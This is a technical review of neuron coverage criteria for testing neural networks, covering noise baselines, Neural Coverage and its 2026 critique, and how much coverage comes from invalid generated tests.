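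The paper's explanation is that training makes most of a network's parameters respond to features of the training images, and noise has few of those features. ImageNet's middle position fits this, since photographs contain edges and shapes that even a network trained to read digits can detect. But noise both lacks structure and was absent from training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The paper also doesn't give the strength of the noise, which could matter a good deal.

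### From parameters to neurons

Most coverage criteria count neurons, and the gap between noise and data is probably smaller for neurons than for parameters. In a ReLU network, the gradient for a weight that connects two neurons is zero if either neuron is inactive. A fully connected layer has a weight for every pair of neurons across two adjacent layers, so the share of activated weights is roughly the product of the shares of active neurons in those layers. If 60% of the neurons in each layer are active, 36% of the weights are activated, compared with about 12% if 35% of the neurons are active. A threefold gap in activated parameters can therefore come from a less than twofold gap in active neurons.

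One such layer, the larger fully connected layer, dominates the CIFAR-10 score. It holds between 86% and 94% of that network's parameters, based on the published layer sizes; the exact share depends on how the earlier layers handle the borders of the image. Those earlier layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position, so even a noise image has many chances to activate each weight. The 12% and 36% therefore mostly reflect activation in that one late layer.

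The 13% figure for MNIST is even harder to translate into neuron coverage (NC). A Tanh neuron has a tiny gradient when its input is very large, so if noise drives a neuron to its maximum, the weights feeding it count as inactive, even though NC would count the neuron as covered. The figure may mean that noise barely activated the neurons, or that it drove many of them to their limits.

### Average coverage and union coverage

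A tester usually wants to know what a whole suite covers, which is the union of what its inputs activate. Luo and colleagues compared noise with data only by the average for single images, and the two can point in opposite directions. Take a network with ten parameters and two sets of ten inputs:

| What each input activates | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, a different one each time | 10% | 100% |
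| The same five parameters each time | 50% | 50% |

Noise images activated an average of 12% of the CIFAR-10 network's parameters. If every image activated the same 12%, a thousand images would still cover only 12%. If each image activated an independent random 12%, n images would cover 1 − 0.88^n, which is 72% for ten images and 92% for twenty. Twenty training images that the team chose one by one for the largest gain in coverage covered 82%. The published average is therefore consistent with a set of noise images covering much less than real data or slightly more.

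Noise images probably overlap a lot in what they activate, because they are statistically alike and each neuron in a later layer combines so many pixels that the differences tend to cancel. Training images also overlap. If each one activated 36% independently of the others, ten would cover about 99%, but the ten best training images covered only about 78%. Luo and colleagues don't report the combined coverage of several noise images, so their results don't show whether noise images overlap more.

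The researchers found that inputs from outside the dataset can activate parameters that real data miss. The whole training set left about 8% of the CIFAR-10 network's parameters unactivated. Starting from blank images, they used gradient search to adjust the images until the unactivated part of the network classified them correctly. The first ten synthetic images covered only about 66% of the parameters, but with enough of them coverage rose to almost 100%. This doesn't show that noise would do the same, because the search was designed to activate those parameters, and the synthetic digits it produced share some features with real ones, such as the circle in a 0.

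A union comparison with NC would have a different problem, because real images can quickly reach most or all of the available coverage. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a few training inputs can reach 100% NC. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues showed that 25 randomly selected MNIST test images came close to it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports that two inputs were enough for LeNet-1 at a threshold of zero.

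Sekhon also gives an average coverage of 30.5% for ten random test inputs over LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that most test inputs activate all the neurons of LeNet-1, since full coverage of that network alone would bring the average to at least 33%. If a few inputs do activate all the neurons, noise can at best match real data, and a useful comparison needs a higher activation threshold or a finer criterion such as KMNC.

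### Noise, photographs and nearly flat images

The best neuron-level figures come from research on energy use. Some hardware saves energy by skipping activations that equal zero, and an attacker can waste energy with images that leave few zeros. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, studied how such images work. As baselines, they measured the average share of non-zero activations after ReLU for 50,000 noise images, with pixel values drawn uniformly from the full range, and for 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. This share amounts to the NC of a single image at a threshold of zero, if each position in a convolutional layer counts as a neuron. The last column gives the results for their nearly flat images, which are a single shade of grey or black with very faint noise.

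| Network | Noise | Photographs | Nearly flat images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.5% | 59.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 47.3% | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.7% | 51.1% | 57.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39.5% | 39.7% | 46.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 48.6% | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.4% | 62.1% | 68.4% |

Noise activated fewer neurons than photographs did on six of the seven networks. The 2019 result was in the same direction, but its gap was much larger. Here the gap is largest on ResNet-18, at about ten percentage points, and close to zero on DenseNet-161.

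The nearly flat images depict nothing, yet they activate every network more than the photographs do, which counts against the idea that structure is what activates a network. Müller and Quiring attribute this to how the layers interact. A convolutional filter responds to a pattern, so its outputs on a flat surface all lie close to zero. Batch normalization then rescales and shifts these outputs by constants fixed in training. In these networks, the shift makes a value near zero positive more often than negative, so it can move the whole narrow cluster above zero, where ReLU keeps it. The outputs for a detailed image are more spread out, and only some of them end up positive.

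Many neurons can therefore count as active even when their filters have detected no pattern. Flat photographs, such as those dominated by sky or open water, score high for the same reason: the 100 photographs with the most non-zero activations averaged 68.0% on ResNet-18. Müller and Quiring only checked whether each activation was zero, so a higher threshold might reverse the ranking. Their figures are also averages for single images, so they don't show the combined coverage of many noise images.

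*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) replaced every image in a large photograph dataset with random pixels and trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on them. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. The first four layers had fewer active neurons than after training on photographs, and the last few had more. Sparse activity therefore doesn't depend on structure in the training images. Showing photographs to such a network would be a good test of the 2019 explanation, because the network was trained on noise and structured images would be new to it.

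*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses random images as a baseline. It tests networks that turn camera images into electrical stimulation for visual implants, and "fully random images" are one of its eleven fuzzing strategies. The tests aim to find unsafe stimulation rather than to increase neuron coverage.

### Random words

The nearest text equivalent of random pixels is a sequence of random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, gave the model Gemma 7B a passage from Wikipedia, the same passage with its tokens shuffled, and a sequence of random tokens. They plotted relative activation strength in one layer over the first 512 tokens. Within each sequence, largely the same neurons had relatively strong activations from token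 to token, and this pattern was perhaps even more consistent for the shuffled and random sequences. They suggest that "something within language actually diversifies the activations".

If that holds generally, random text would have a low union for its length, because each additional token would mostly repeat the same neurons. The evidence is one picture of one layer, with no coverage score. Dong and colleagues also found that the leading neurons in most layers tend to differ between natural passages, but they did not report the same comparison for random sequences.

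Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, used 2,000 news passages and 2,000 random sequences that kept the usual proportions of nouns, verbs and punctuation. They replaced the opening of one sequence with the opening of another and measured how much more alike the activations became in a middle layer of LLaMA-3-8B. A longer shared opening had a slightly stronger effect in random text, with a regression coefficient of 4.12 against 3.91 in natural text. They interpreted the difference as a sign that meaning disturbs the pattern. But each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be chance. The study also measured how similar the activations of two sequences were, not coverage.

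### Random exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and it sometimes tries random actions. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measured neuron coverage (NC) for two networks learning Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. They trained each network five times, each time for 1,000 attempts, or episodes, of at most 200 steps.

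Trujillo and colleagues counted a neuron as covered if it had been active at any point so far. Average coverage during training was 95% for the first network and 86% for the second, and it fell by 45% and 30% in testing. A shortage of test inputs is unlikely to explain the drop, since there were 37,260 and 74,240 test episodes, compared with 5,000 for training. They conclude that extensive exploration gives the best coverage.

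This is weak evidence that randomness raises coverage. The network's weights change during training, so the union combines neurons covered in many versions of the network. A neuron may count as covered because its weights changed rather than because the car reached a new state. Random actions were also rare. The agent initially chose every action at random, but the rate fell by 0.05 after each episode and would reach its minimum of 0.01 after about 20 of the 1,000 episodes.

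Random actions are also much less disordered than random pixels. The car still obeys the simulated physics, so the network only receives positions and speeds that can occur. A car that accelerates at random will seldom build enough momentum to leave the valley, so it misses many of the states a skilled driver would reach. In *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kusari (2020) warns more generally that relying on randomness in simulation may leave gaps in coverage, especially when a state has many dimensions.

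Trujillo and colleagues also found a correlation between the NC of each episode and its reward of −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second. A low reward means that the agent did badly, so the second network's higher-coverage episodes tended to be failures, which are what a tester is looking for. The correlation therefore doesn't really support the doubt in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which cites the study among reasons to question whether NC helps to generate tests for such agents. Many of those failures may come from early training, when the network had learned little and acted more at random. Running random and skilled drivers through one finished network, with the same number of steps each, would remove that confound.

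## Noisy copies compared with a real test set

A picture made of random pixels differs from a photograph both because it is noisy and because it shows nothing. A noisy copy of a photograph differs from the original only in the noise, so it shows the same scene and should get the same label. If noisy copies of a few photographs raise coverage more than an equal number of new photographs do, new content can't explain the larger increase.

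Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison in the paper that introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which they presented in 2023 at ICSE, a large software engineering conference. Kim and colleagues presented a critique of the whole paper at ICSE 2026. They object to NLC itself and to how the paper compares test suites, but they don't dispute the measurements.

### Three suites and what each one added

The first suite was the ordinary test set, which for CIFAR-10 contains 10,000 images. The second held 10,000 noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen test images, and the third held 100,000 such copies. The team first ran the training data through the network, then counted only the coverage that each suite added beyond that of the training data.

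In their view, a good criterion should score the real test set highest, because it holds thousands of different photographs. The large noisy suite should come second and the small one last. They compared only how each criterion ranked the suites, because scores on different criteria have no common scale. The table gives the gains for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and its numbers are comparable only within a row.

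| Criterion | Real test set | Noisy copies, same size | Noisy copies, ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| KMNC, 100 slices | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| SNAC | 0 | 0.97 | 2.62 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond to the quantity of inputs. The last two columns partly support this, since ten times as many noisy copies gained 1.8 times as much NC and 2.7 times as much SNAC. But quantity cannot explain the difference between the first two columns, because those suites are the same size. The 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs gained more coverage than 10,000 real photographs on all three older criteria, and three times as much on KMNC. KMNC barely rose when the noisy suite grew tenfold, so the noise affected it far more than the quantity did.

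The choice of starting set probably contributed to this. The 50,000 training images had already filled the slices that ordinary images reach easily, so the remaining slices were ones that real test images rarely reach. Chen and colleagues started from 5,000 real test images instead, and found that adding another 5,000 real images raised KMNC slightly more than adding the same number of adversarial ones. The two results are compatible if noise mainly helps to reach the slices that remain empty after a great deal of real data.

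Those slices are probably near the ends of a neuron's range, where training activations are sparse. White noise makes neighbouring pixels vary independently, which is rare in photographs, so a filter that responds to fine texture may react more strongly to the noise than to almost any photograph. This explanation is consistent with the SNAC row, which shows that the noise pushed some neurons beyond their training maximum. However, the experiment did not trace where in the range the new slices were.

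The real test images' SNAC score of zero on CIFAR-10 is surprising. If the training and test images come from the same source, each of the 60,000 images is equally likely to produce a neuron's highest activation, and for about one neuron in six that image should be in the test set. On MNIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, the same argument predicts 14.3% of neurons, and Ma and colleagues measured 14.9% on LeNet-5. The zero on CIFAR-10 suggests that something widened the training ranges. The network may respond more strongly to images it has trained on, or the team may have calculated the ranges from altered training images as well as the originals. With a baseline of zero, a test suite can beat the real images on SNAC by pushing just one neuron past its training maximum.

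### How Neural Coverage works

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet eight requirements. A criterion should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, account for correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed, and consider the density of that distribution, which is high for common activations and low for unusual ones. It should also be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as matrix operations on modern hardware, update efficiently as new tests arrive, and work without settings the tester has to choose. By their analysis, no earlier criterion meets all eight.

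The first and last requirements rule out thresholds and slices, so NLC measures the spread of the activations directly. For a single neuron n with output o_n, the spread is the variance

var(n) = E[(o_n − E[o_n])²]

where E is the average over all inputs in the suite. For two neurons n and p, the covariance

cov(n, p) = E[(o_n − E[o_n]) × (o_p − E[o_p])]

is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A layer with m neurons has an m × m table of these numbers, called the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal. NLC averages the absolute values of all the entries in this table and then adds up the layers:

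NLC(layer) = (sum of |cov(n, p)| over all pairs of neurons in the layer, including each neuron with itself) / m²

NLC = sum of NLC(layer) over all layers

In the earlier two-neuron example, image A has activations (0.9, 0.1), its noisy copy C has (1.05, 0.1) and the new object D has (0.1, 0.9). In a suite of A and D, both variances are 0.16 and the covariance is −0.16, so the absolute values add up to 0.64 and NLC is 0.16. In a suite of A and C, only the first neuron varies, and NLC is 0.0014. Adding the new object to A gives an NLC over a hundred times as high as adding the noisy copy, and the tester does not have to set a threshold.

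For a single neuron, NLC is a measure of diversity in activation space. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the activations of two inputs drawn at random from the suite, if the same input may come up twice. This makes NLC quite different from a count of neurons or slices. If n inputs give a neuron a mean activation of μ and a variance of σ², a further input with activation x raises the variance only if

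(x − μ)² > σ² × (n + 1) / n

In a large suite, x must therefore lie more than about one standard deviation from the mean. A tester who uses NLC to choose inputs collects those with extreme activations and gains nothing by filling a gap in the middle of the range.

NLC can rise even when the tester adds an exact duplicate. Four inputs with activations 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a variance of 18.75. A second copy of the last input raises it to 24, although it triggers no new behavior in the network. A duplicate never raises coverage under a counting criterion, because it can't hit a new neuron or slice.

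NLC is the only one of the four criteria that put the suites in the expected order, and its gain from real images was about twenty times its gain from an equal number of noisy copies. But the large noisy suite gained about nine times as much NLC as the small one, even though both came from 100 photographs. In relative terms, NLC responded far more to the number of noisy copies than the older criteria did. This did not count against NLC in the test because the expected order places the larger noisy suite above the smaller one.

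### Disturbed images that keep their label

In a further experiment, Yuan and colleagues studied faults, which in this paper means adversarial images, made with the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They expected suites of these images to score higher than the real test set, and on many of the older criteria the suites did. The scores could have risen because of the errors or just because of the disturbance.

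To separate the two, the team used the same attacks to add disturbances to 1,000 random test images without changing the network's predictions. Because these images have no new content and cause no new errors, and the real test set has 10,000 images, the team expected them to score above zero but below the real test set.

NLC was the only criterion to rank the suites in this order. On NBC and SNAC, the 1,000 images with a Carlini-Wagner disturbance scored higher than the 10,000 real ones. Suite size can't explain this result, since the smaller suite scored higher, and neither can new content or new errors, which leaves only the disturbance.

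Earlier results for the same attack differed. In their 2018 paper on surprise adequacy, Kim and colleagues added Carlini-Wagner images to the CIFAR-10 test set and found that KMNC, NBC and SNAC changed little, while images from another attack, BIM-B, raised all three significantly. On ResNet-20, Chen and colleagues found at most a weak link between SNAC and the share of adversarial images for three attacks that keep the disturbance small. The contrast may come from the low baseline. If 10,000 real images score close to zero on a boundary criterion, even a tiny effect puts the disturbed images ahead. Pure disturbance can outscore new content on NBC and SNAC, as the ranking shows, but the increase in these scores from small disturbances may be slight.

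Kim and colleagues object to the expected order because they think a suite that finds many faults need not have high coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash covers much less code than a broad suite that triggers none. They also argue that the disturbed images are useful tests, because an attack pushes an image towards the boundary between two classes even if it does not change the label. A later version of the network, trained on more data, might make mistakes near that boundary.

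They tested this with DeepCrime, a tool that makes faulty versions of a network (mutants) by imitating common developer mistakes. A suite kills a mutant if its results reveal the fault. Of 101 CIFAR-10 mutants, the real test set killed 44 and its disturbed counterpart killed 46, which contradicts the idea that the disturbed images must be the weaker suite. The difference is only two mutants, though, and the team apparently disturbed the whole test set here instead of 1,000 images, so this comparison lacked the tenfold size difference that made the original result striking.

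The objection also does not change the result for NBC and SNAC. These criteria count extreme activations, and an image can be near a class boundary without producing them. Disturbed images may well be worth including in a test suite because they lie near a boundary, but a tester who wants images near a boundary could look for them directly, for example by choosing images for which the network's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal.

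### Fuzzing with Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a fuzzer. They counted the inputs that caused errors and used the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance to judge how natural the images looked. They measured the variety of the errors by the number of classes involved. For runs that reached the same number of classes, they added an entropy score, which Guo and colleagues give as

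−(1 / |C|) × (sum of p_c × log p_c over all classes c)

where |C| is the number of classes and p_c is the share of wrong predictions in class c. With ten classes and natural logarithms, the score is 0.23 if the errors spread evenly over all classes and 0.07 if half of them fall in one class and half in another.

The runs guided by NLC produced errors of better quality and greater variety. Kim and colleagues, who reject most of the paper's other comparisons, call this study "straightforward and properly-designed". They recommend the method in general, because a criterion that guides a search towards useful failures has shown some practical value, regardless of what its score measures.

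However, the comparison with random fuzzing is not entirely fair, because only the guided runs used the check that rejects invalid images. Without that check, a fuzzer can keep distorting an image until it is barely recognisable, which tends to produce more errors and less natural images regardless of coverage. If NLC-guided images look more natural than random ones, the check alone could be the reason. The comparisons between criteria are fairer because every guided run used the check.

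The measure of variety is also limited, because errors spread over all ten classes may share one cause, such as sensitivity to blur, while errors within one class may have several. The study shows that NLC is better than the older criteria at guiding a fuzzer to errors spread over classes. It does not show that NLC leads the fuzzer to new content, which still has to come from the seeds.

### Whether the real test set is more diverse

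The expected order of the three suites assumes that the real test set is more diverse than the noisy copies and that a more diverse suite should have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues dispute both assumptions, because diversity is not the same as coverage and depends on the space used to measure it.

Papers disagree about whether noisy copies are diverse. In their survey, Guo and colleagues cite the white-noise experiment as a way to produce "feature-diverse" inputs, but Yuan and colleagues meant the noisy copies to lack diversity. The survey lists six studies that compare coverage across suites with different levels of feature diversity and another six that vary the number or balance of classes, and it finds no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria. The 2026 critique describes the fixed ranking of suites as unique to Yuan and colleagues, but the doubts about that ranking apply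 to any study that assumes which suite is more diverse.

On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues also summarised each suite by a histogram of neuron activations and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between that histogram and the one for the full test set. The divergence is zero for identical histograms and increases as the histograms become more different. They averaged the histograms and repeated the procedure over 20 separately trained networks.

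| Suite | Divergence from the full test set |
|---|---|
| 100 images, one from the centre of each of 100 clusters | 0.0000218 |
| Noisy copies of those 100 images | 0.0000795 |
| Noisy copies of 100 random images | 0.0000587 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

Noisy copies of 100 random images, the kind Yuan and colleagues used, were almost two hundred times closer to the full test set than noisy copies of images from a single cluster, a group of test images with similar activations. Kim and colleagues conclude that noisy suites are not necessarily less diverse than the real test set, and that their diversity depends heavily on how the tester picks the original images.

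However, the divergence measures how closely a suite resembles the full test set, not how diverse it is. A random sample of 100 photographs contains roughly the right mix of animals and vehicles and will produce roughly the right mix of activations, but it leaves out any unusual images among the other 9,900. Rare activations barely change an averaged histogram, but coverage gains over the training data depend on them. If noisy suites have nearly the same histogram as the real test set but gain three times as much KMNC, the extra gain presumably comes from a small share of unusual activations.

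A second measurement has a similar limitation. Kim and colleagues projected the test images into a space with fewer dimensions, grouped them into clusters and scored a suite by how many clusters it reached. The best number of clusters was 40, so by this measure 40 images, one chosen from each cluster, were as diverse as the whole test set. If the clusters were equal in size, 100 images chosen at random would reach about 37 of them, so the measure can hardly distinguish 100 images from 10,000.

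The critique establishes that the ranking is an assumption and that some measures of diversity hardly separate the suites. None of its measurements shows that noisy copies are more diverse than the real test set. The ranking is clearly right in the ordinary sense of content, because 10,000 photographs show more things than 100 do. Whether a coverage score should reflect content depends on what the tester wants to find.

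### Scores that fall and scores that depend on order

Kim and colleagues' stronger objection to NLC as a coverage criterion is that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is zero and the variance is 100. If the tester adds two inputs with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5. The score drops by more than a third, even though the suite has lost no tests and the new inputs may well be interesting boundary cases.

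A measure of diversity can reasonably fall when tests are added, just as the average distance between people in a room falls when two more stand near the middle. The same drop isn't reasonable in a measure of coverage, because new tests can't undo what earlier tests exercised.

Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and proposed updating the score only when an input raises it, and ignoring the input otherwise. The score then never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs with ±10 come first, the tester ignores those with ±5 and ends with a score of 100. If the inputs with ±5 come first, they raise the score from zero to 25, the inputs with ±10 then raise it to 62.5, and the tester keeps all four.

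To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled the real test sets 20 times and calculated the repaired NLC each time. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores as a share of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG-16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A gap of 10% would be a nuisance for a tester who tracks progress from one version of a suite to the next, but it is too small to overturn the white-noise result. The standard errors in the critique imply an average score of about 1.9 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so shuffling changed the score by about 0.03. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger difference of 0.56 between the gains for the real images (1.03) and the large noisy suite (0.47). The comparison is rough because the two papers used different starting sets.

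Order matters less in fuzzing, because a different sequence of seeds would change the search under any criterion. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still be useful for comparing test suites in research and for guiding test generators, although its tendency to fall is a drawback for the latter.

NLC also has no upper limit, so it can't be expressed as a percentage, and testers can't tell from the score when to stop. Yuan and colleagues reply that neural coverage isn't comparable to software coverage and that testers should make the score as high as they can. The critique cites the standard definition from software testing, in which a coverage criterion sets specific requirements for a test suite to meet. KMNC fits this definition because the suite has to hit each slice, but NLC sets no such requirements. The critique acknowledges that 100% coverage is rarely practical even for ordinary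 software, but developers there can still set a reasonable target.

The critique attributes these problems to the wish to avoid thresholds and settings. It suggests that a continuous criterion might still escape the problems by measuring a volume. For a single neuron, the simplest such measure is the distance between the lowest and highest activation. In the example, this distance is still 20 after the inputs with ±5 are added, regardless of order. But a single outlier image could greatly increase the distance, so such a criterion might reward injected noise even more than SNAC does.

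### What the layer totals conceal

Kim and colleagues also criticize the formula for summing over the covariance matrix, which discards the pattern of the correlations. In their example, two layers each have three neurons with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 1 and 3 are uncorrelated. In the second layer, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with both. The absolute values in each matrix add up to 16, so the two layers have the same NLC. Their other criticism is that the sum counts every covariance twice, because the matrix is symmetric, but each variance only once.

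They suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the volume the activations occupy and equals 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. It takes longer to compute, and they concede that it wouldn't solve the problems of order and falling scores. It also equals zero whenever one neuron in the layer never varies or the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. Wide layers would therefore score zero on small suites, however varied the inputs.

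Their other complaint, which has more bearing on the experiments, is about the sum over layers. Kim and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to NLC and found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total on every network and dataset they tested. Layers with larger activations have larger variances, so they dominate the total. But the size of the activations is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's outputs by ten and divide the next layer's incoming weights by ten without changing any predictions, yet that layer's contribution to NLC would rise a hundredfold. KMNC and SNAC would stay the same, because the training ranges would scale with the outputs.

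NLC may also resist noise because it depends almost entirely on the last layer, whose outputs determine the predicted class. Noise that leaves an image recognisable will often change these outputs little, and in the experiment with disturbed images the team deliberately kept the predictions unchanged. A criterion that relies this heavily on the last layer may therefore resist noise whatever its formula. KMNC, by contrast, gives every neuron the same weight, including the many in early layers that respond to texture. Yuan and colleagues attribute NLC's success to its use of distributions and correlations, but neither paper compares NLC with an older criterion on the last layer alone.

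### Which of the findings survive

The critique doesn't undermine the equal-size comparison, which doesn't depend on any ranking of the suites. Noisy copies of 100 images added more NC, KMNC and SNAC to the training data than 10,000 real images did, whether or not real photographs deserve a higher score. It is uncertain how general this result is. The networks are old, and the 2026 critique used the same ones without repeating the coverage comparison. The pattern also may not hold for language. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design on text, and real texts ranked first on NBC and SNAC every time.

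The explanation that older criteria respond to quantity is only partly right. It fits NC and SNAC fairly well when the tester adds more noisy copies, but it fails for KMNC and for every comparison at equal size. A better explanation is that after a large amount of real data, mostly unusual activations are left for these criteria to count, and noise produces those easily. Disturbed images can outscore real ones on NBC and SNAC, which supports this explanation whether or not those images make good tests.

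The claim that NLC is a better coverage criterion does not hold as originally stated, because the score either falls when tests are added or depends on their order. NLC may still be a useful measure of how widely a suite's activations spread, particularly in the last layer. Its score was about twenty times higher for new photographs than for the same number of noisy copies, on a network where the older criteria gave the copies higher scores.

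The fuzzing results are a valid comparison between criteria. They are much less informative about whether coverage guidance is worth using, because that depends on a comparison with the random baseline, which was run under different rules. Guo and colleagues find the same gap in the wider literature, where most studies count the errors that a guided generator finds and few isolate what the guidance contributed.

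## How much coverage comes from invalid inputs

Generators that search for higher coverage can produce invalid images, which fall outside the kind of data the network is meant to handle. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa measured how many invalid images three generators produce and how much coverage comes from them. Their figures depend on an automatic validity check that did badly when other researchers later compared it with human judgement.

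### Scoring whether an image belongs to the data

The check uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained on the same images as the network under test. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, giving a mean and a spread for each. The program draws a sample z from these ranges, and the decoder turns z into a mean μ(z) and a spread σ(z) for every pixel. The image's score is its probability under the decoder's output:

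score(x) = p(x | μ(z), σ(z))

A VAE rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a low score suggests that an image comes from a different source.

To turn scores into decisions, Dola and colleagues needed examples of invalid data. For MNIST they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. For SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, they used CIFAR-10. They scored both the valid and the invalid images, tried a range of cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

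F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F is high only if the cut-off rejects few digits and accepts few clothes. It was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. The team counted any generated test that scored below the cut-off as invalid. They did not test CIFAR-10 classifiers, because a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers higher scores than CIFAR-10 images, which makes a good cut-off hard to find.

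### The share of invalid tests

The team ran DeepXplore with each of its three rules for altering images: lighting, occlusion by a small patch, and blackout of small squares. DLFuzz adds slight noise to a seed image to raise neuron coverage and try to make a single network misclassify it. DeepConcolic runs the network normally and also searches for inputs that meet the coverage goals those runs missed. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from one image and had a twelve-hour limit. Four of the eight networks classify MNIST digits, and the other four classify house numbers.

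On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the share varied widely. Every DeepConcolic test was invalid. On the MNIST networks, more than 90% of DeepXplore's occlusion images were invalid, compared with less than 1% of its blackout images. Of its lighting images, 94% were invalid on LeNet-1, 63% on LeNet-5 and less than 1% on the other two. For DLFuzz, the invalid share was 36–46% on three MNIST networks, less than 1% on the fourth, and 9–20% on the house-number networks.

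The team repeated the sorting with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones and so gives the whole image an explicit probability. It matched the VAE's F-measure of 0.99 in separating digits from clothes, and it also rejected everything from DeepConcolic. However, it rejected all the DLFuzz images for the MNIST networks, including those for the fourth network, where the VAE had accepted more than 99%. Two validators that separate digits from clothes equally well can therefore disagree almost completely about slightly noisy digits. The 42% figure depends as much on the particular VAE and its cut-off as on the generators.

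### Coverage from valid and invalid tests

Dola and colleagues then measured NC, KMNC, NBC and SNAC separately for the valid and invalid tests. Eight networks, three generators and four criteria gave 96 comparisons. Invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of the comparisons. In 25%, adding the invalid tests raised total coverage by more than ten percentage points. The table gives KMNC with 100 slices for two of the networks.

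| Network and generator | Valid tests | Invalid tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, DeepXplore | 12.5% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| LeNet-5, DLFuzz | 45.8% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| LeNet-5, DeepConcolic | none | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| VGG-19, DeepXplore | 24.7% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| VGG-19, DLFuzz | 41.4% | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| VGG-19, DeepConcolic | none | 15.2% | 15.2% |

DeepConcolic inflates both headline figures. It produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in all 32 of its comparisons, and it produced 15 of the 24 gains above ten points. Without DeepConcolic, invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), including five ties at zero. The other nine large gains came from DeepXplore, eight of them on KMNC, and DLFuzz had none.

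On MNIST, DeepXplore's valid tests scored at most 0.4% on the boundary criteria, NBC and SNAC, while its invalid tests scored between 1.8% and 6.8%. Almost all the activity outside the training range therefore came from images that the VAE rejected. On two of the four house-number networks, however, valid tests scored higher than invalid ones.

The valid and invalid groups also differed in size. On the fourth MNIST network, less than 1% of the DLFuzz images were invalid, and they had a KMNC of 1.6%, against 47.5% for the valid ones. That gap is mostly due to the number of images in each group. Group size may also have raised the coverage of invalid tests wherever DeepXplore produced more of them.

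A small example in the paper does compare equal numbers, using the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. With DLFuzz, the valid tests covered 24 neurons and the invalid ones 23. With DeepXplore, they covered 36 and 35, and the two groups together covered 42. The settings must have differed from those of the main experiment, where DeepXplore's valid tests covered only 20 of these neurons. The researchers did not try adding another 100 valid tests instead, which might also have covered some of the six neurons that the invalid tests added.

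For test sets of equal size, neuron coverage (NC) was nearly the same whether the tests were valid or invalid. This is a problem for testers even if invalid tests don't usually score higher. In ordinary software, an invalid input usually runs separate error-handling code, so the coverage it adds is limited to that code. A neural network has no separate code for invalid inputs, so valid and invalid inputs activate largely the same neurons and add to the same score.

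### Adding validity to the search

The team's remedy was to reward valid images during the search instead of only discarding invalid ones afterwards. The new version adds the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective J(x):

J_new(x) = J(x) + λ × p(x | μ(z), σ(z))

Here λ is the weight given to validity. After each step, the program keeps the image only if the networks disagree about it and its score reaches the cut-off. The baseline was ordinary DeepXplore with the same check on its output. Both versions used the same 200 seeds and took at most 30 steps from each.

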